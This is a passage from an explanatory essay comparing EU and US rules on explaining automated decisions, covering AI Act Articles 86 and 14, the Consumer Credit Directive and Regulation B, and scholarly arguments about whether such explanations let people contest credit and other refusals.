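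The right applies only to certain high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls, but not ordinary medical diagnosis. If an AI system misread a patient's X-ray, the patient would therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

The article also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because the new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Borrowers can ask for an explanation whenever an assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a loan officer makes the decision. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, they can also state their view and ask the lender to review the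 decision.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override the output or stop the system. The article mentions tools for interpreting the output but doesn't specify how good they must be. A developer might offer a heatmap, even though some heatmap methods produce much the same picture for an untrained network as for a trained one. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for the review, whereas the FDA's guidance treats software for urgent decisions as too hard to review in the time available.

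Neither article has much practical effect yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The law firm DLA Piper gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Because Article 86 depends on Annex III, it too will have little effect in practice until December 2027.

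### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders since the 1970s to give applicants specific reasons for refusing them credit. Under the Act's detailed rules, Regulation B, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them.

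*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the rule, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders have to name a factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear. But they need not say how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, they can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also notes that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

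Lenders can choose the reasons in several ways. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. Another is to compare the applicant with everyone who applied. Here is an invented example:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 33 | 40 |
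| Length of residence | 5 | 10 | 12 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant's biggest shortfall was 18 points, for existing debts. Compared with all applicants, it was 30 points, for payment history. A lender would probably list both factors here. But if a model used twenty factors and the lender named four, the two methods could produce quite different lists, and both lists would be lawful.

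The CFPB used to offer further guidance on AI. In a 2022 circular, it told lenders not to use complex algorithms if they couldn't give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders couldn't tick a reason on the agency's sample form if it wasn't the real one.

The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and when this would reduce the burden on companies. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out that the notice didn't question the content of any of the documents. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance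 Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

The withdrawal of the circulars didn't change the law, Regulation B or the official commentary, so a lender that uses AI must still give accurate reasons. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but the main changes described in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination and special lending programmes, not the reasons for refusals. In the circulars, the CFPB had told lenders plainly that the duty applied when they used complex models. Lenders must now work this out from the general wording of the rules, and the CFPB has said it is reducing enforcement.

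### Who gets an explanation, and what they can do with it

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The person affected | On request | Ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The borrower | On request | Give their view and ask for a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | On request, in practice from December 2027 | Use it in a complaint or lawsuit, since the article itself provides no review |
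| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | While the system is in use | Override the output or stop the system |
| US credit law | The refused applicant | With the refusal or on request | Correct errors, apply again, or complain of discrimination |

Only Article 14 is meant to help someone before the decision takes effect. The other rules help people challenge a decision afterwards or do better next time.

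### A "regulatory fiction"?

Górski argues that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply with the law but people learn nothing they can use. Most explanation methods were designed to help developers improve their models. When researchers showed lawyers text in which an AI had marked the most important words, the lawyers weren't sure how to interpret the markings. A borrower who learns that age contributed 40% to a loan refusal may be just as puzzled.

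Górski proposes that lenders justify their decisions instead, as judges do. A judge has to state the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. A judge who consults an expert can't simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should meet the same standard.

A lender might write: "You have lived at your address for six months. Among our past customers, those who had moved within a year defaulted twice as often, so our policy is to count this against you." A debt adviser could check how long the applicant has lived there, ask for the default figures and question whether the policy is fair. If the lender wrote only "length of residence", the adviser could check only that.

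But a justification can be convincing without giving the real reasons for the decision. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, acknowledges that they sometimes invent facts, and proposes adding logical rules to guide them. Such rules might prevent some false statements, but they wouldn't guarantee that the stated reasons were the ones that led to the refusal. Under the CJEU's ruling, a lender would still have to explain what its system did. The best explanation would therefore include both the factors the system used and why it is reasonable to use them.

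### Showing that a decision was wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common methods such as LIME and counterfactuals can't show that a particular decision was wrong, even if they describe the model correctly and the person's objection is sensible.

Suppose a bank lends only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Its model gives an applicant a 62% chance of repaying $10,000, so the bank refuses. LIME then shows that asking for more money would have raised the estimate, and the model does give 66% for $12,000. A larger loan should be harder to repay, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. But if the applicant's real chance of repaying $10,000 is 60%, the bank was still right to refuse by its own standard. The explanation has revealed an error in the model's estimate for this application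 or a similar one, but it hasn't shown that the decision should change.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision.

One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models on the same data, varying only choices it has no strong reason to make one way or the other. All are about equally accurate, but 60 would refuse this applicant and 40 would approve. Whichever answer the applicant's details support, at least 40 models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants about such disagreements.

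The split means that a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. It doesn't mean that this refusal is that likely to be wrong, because if refusing is the right answer, all 60 models that refuse are right. The split also shows that the choice of model could have decided the outcome, which is a good reason for a person to look at the case.

Incorrect data are stronger evidence. If the file contains someone else's unpaid debt, and the model approves the application once the debt is removed, the bank can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. To find this out, applicants would need a way to run the model with different details. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a similar right to test a decision with changed inputs without seeing how the model works.

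The third kind is evidence that the system did not use. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. These could show that the flag is wrong even if the software made the best possible use of the information it had.

### Opening a challenge

One reply to these criticisms is that an explanation doesn't legally have to prove that a decision was wrong. The CJEU held that the main purpose of the GDPR's right to an explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision. Some of the scholars cited in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) derive the right to an explanation from the right to contest. On this view, an explanation is like a criminal charge, from which the accused learns what they have to answer before a court decides whether it is true.

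This is a good reply to Freiesleben and colleagues, who accept that an error in a nearby case can be a starting point for a challenge. For example, an applicant who learns that asking for more money would have helped has good reason to demand a review. The reply is weaker against Górski, because people can't challenge an explanation they don't understand.

The reply also depends on somebody examining the challenge properly. Under the GDPR, people can ask for human intervention, and the data protection authority can demand the information it needs from the company. Regulation B requires a US lender to give its reasons, but not to reconsider its decision when an applicant disputes them.

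### What an expert could check

Suppose a refused applicant takes the explanation to a debt adviser. If a US notice cites overdue debts, the adviser can compare the notice with the applicant's credit report in a few minutes and may find that a debt belongs to someone else. But the notice needn't state how much the debts mattered, so the adviser can't tell whether correcting the report would change the decision.

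An explanation that meets the CJEU's standard has to make clear which personal data the system used and how, and it may state what change would have led to approval. The adviser could then tell whether a mistake in the file mattered to the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive uses similar language and also provides for a review of the decision, but courts have not yet settled how much detail it requires.

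The adviser cannot confirm from either explanation that the stated reasons were the real ones. Someone has to examine the system itself to confirm that, and a regulator or court is better placed than the adviser to insist on such an examination.

Article 86 requires less. A welfare office might satisfy it by writing that a caseworker relied on a risk score based on income and household size. An expert could check both figures but would learn little about whether the score was reasonable.

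Article 14 lets a reviewer reject a wrong decision before it harms anyone. But a hospital could train its doctors, warn them about automation bias and give them an override button, and they might still have no explanation they could check.
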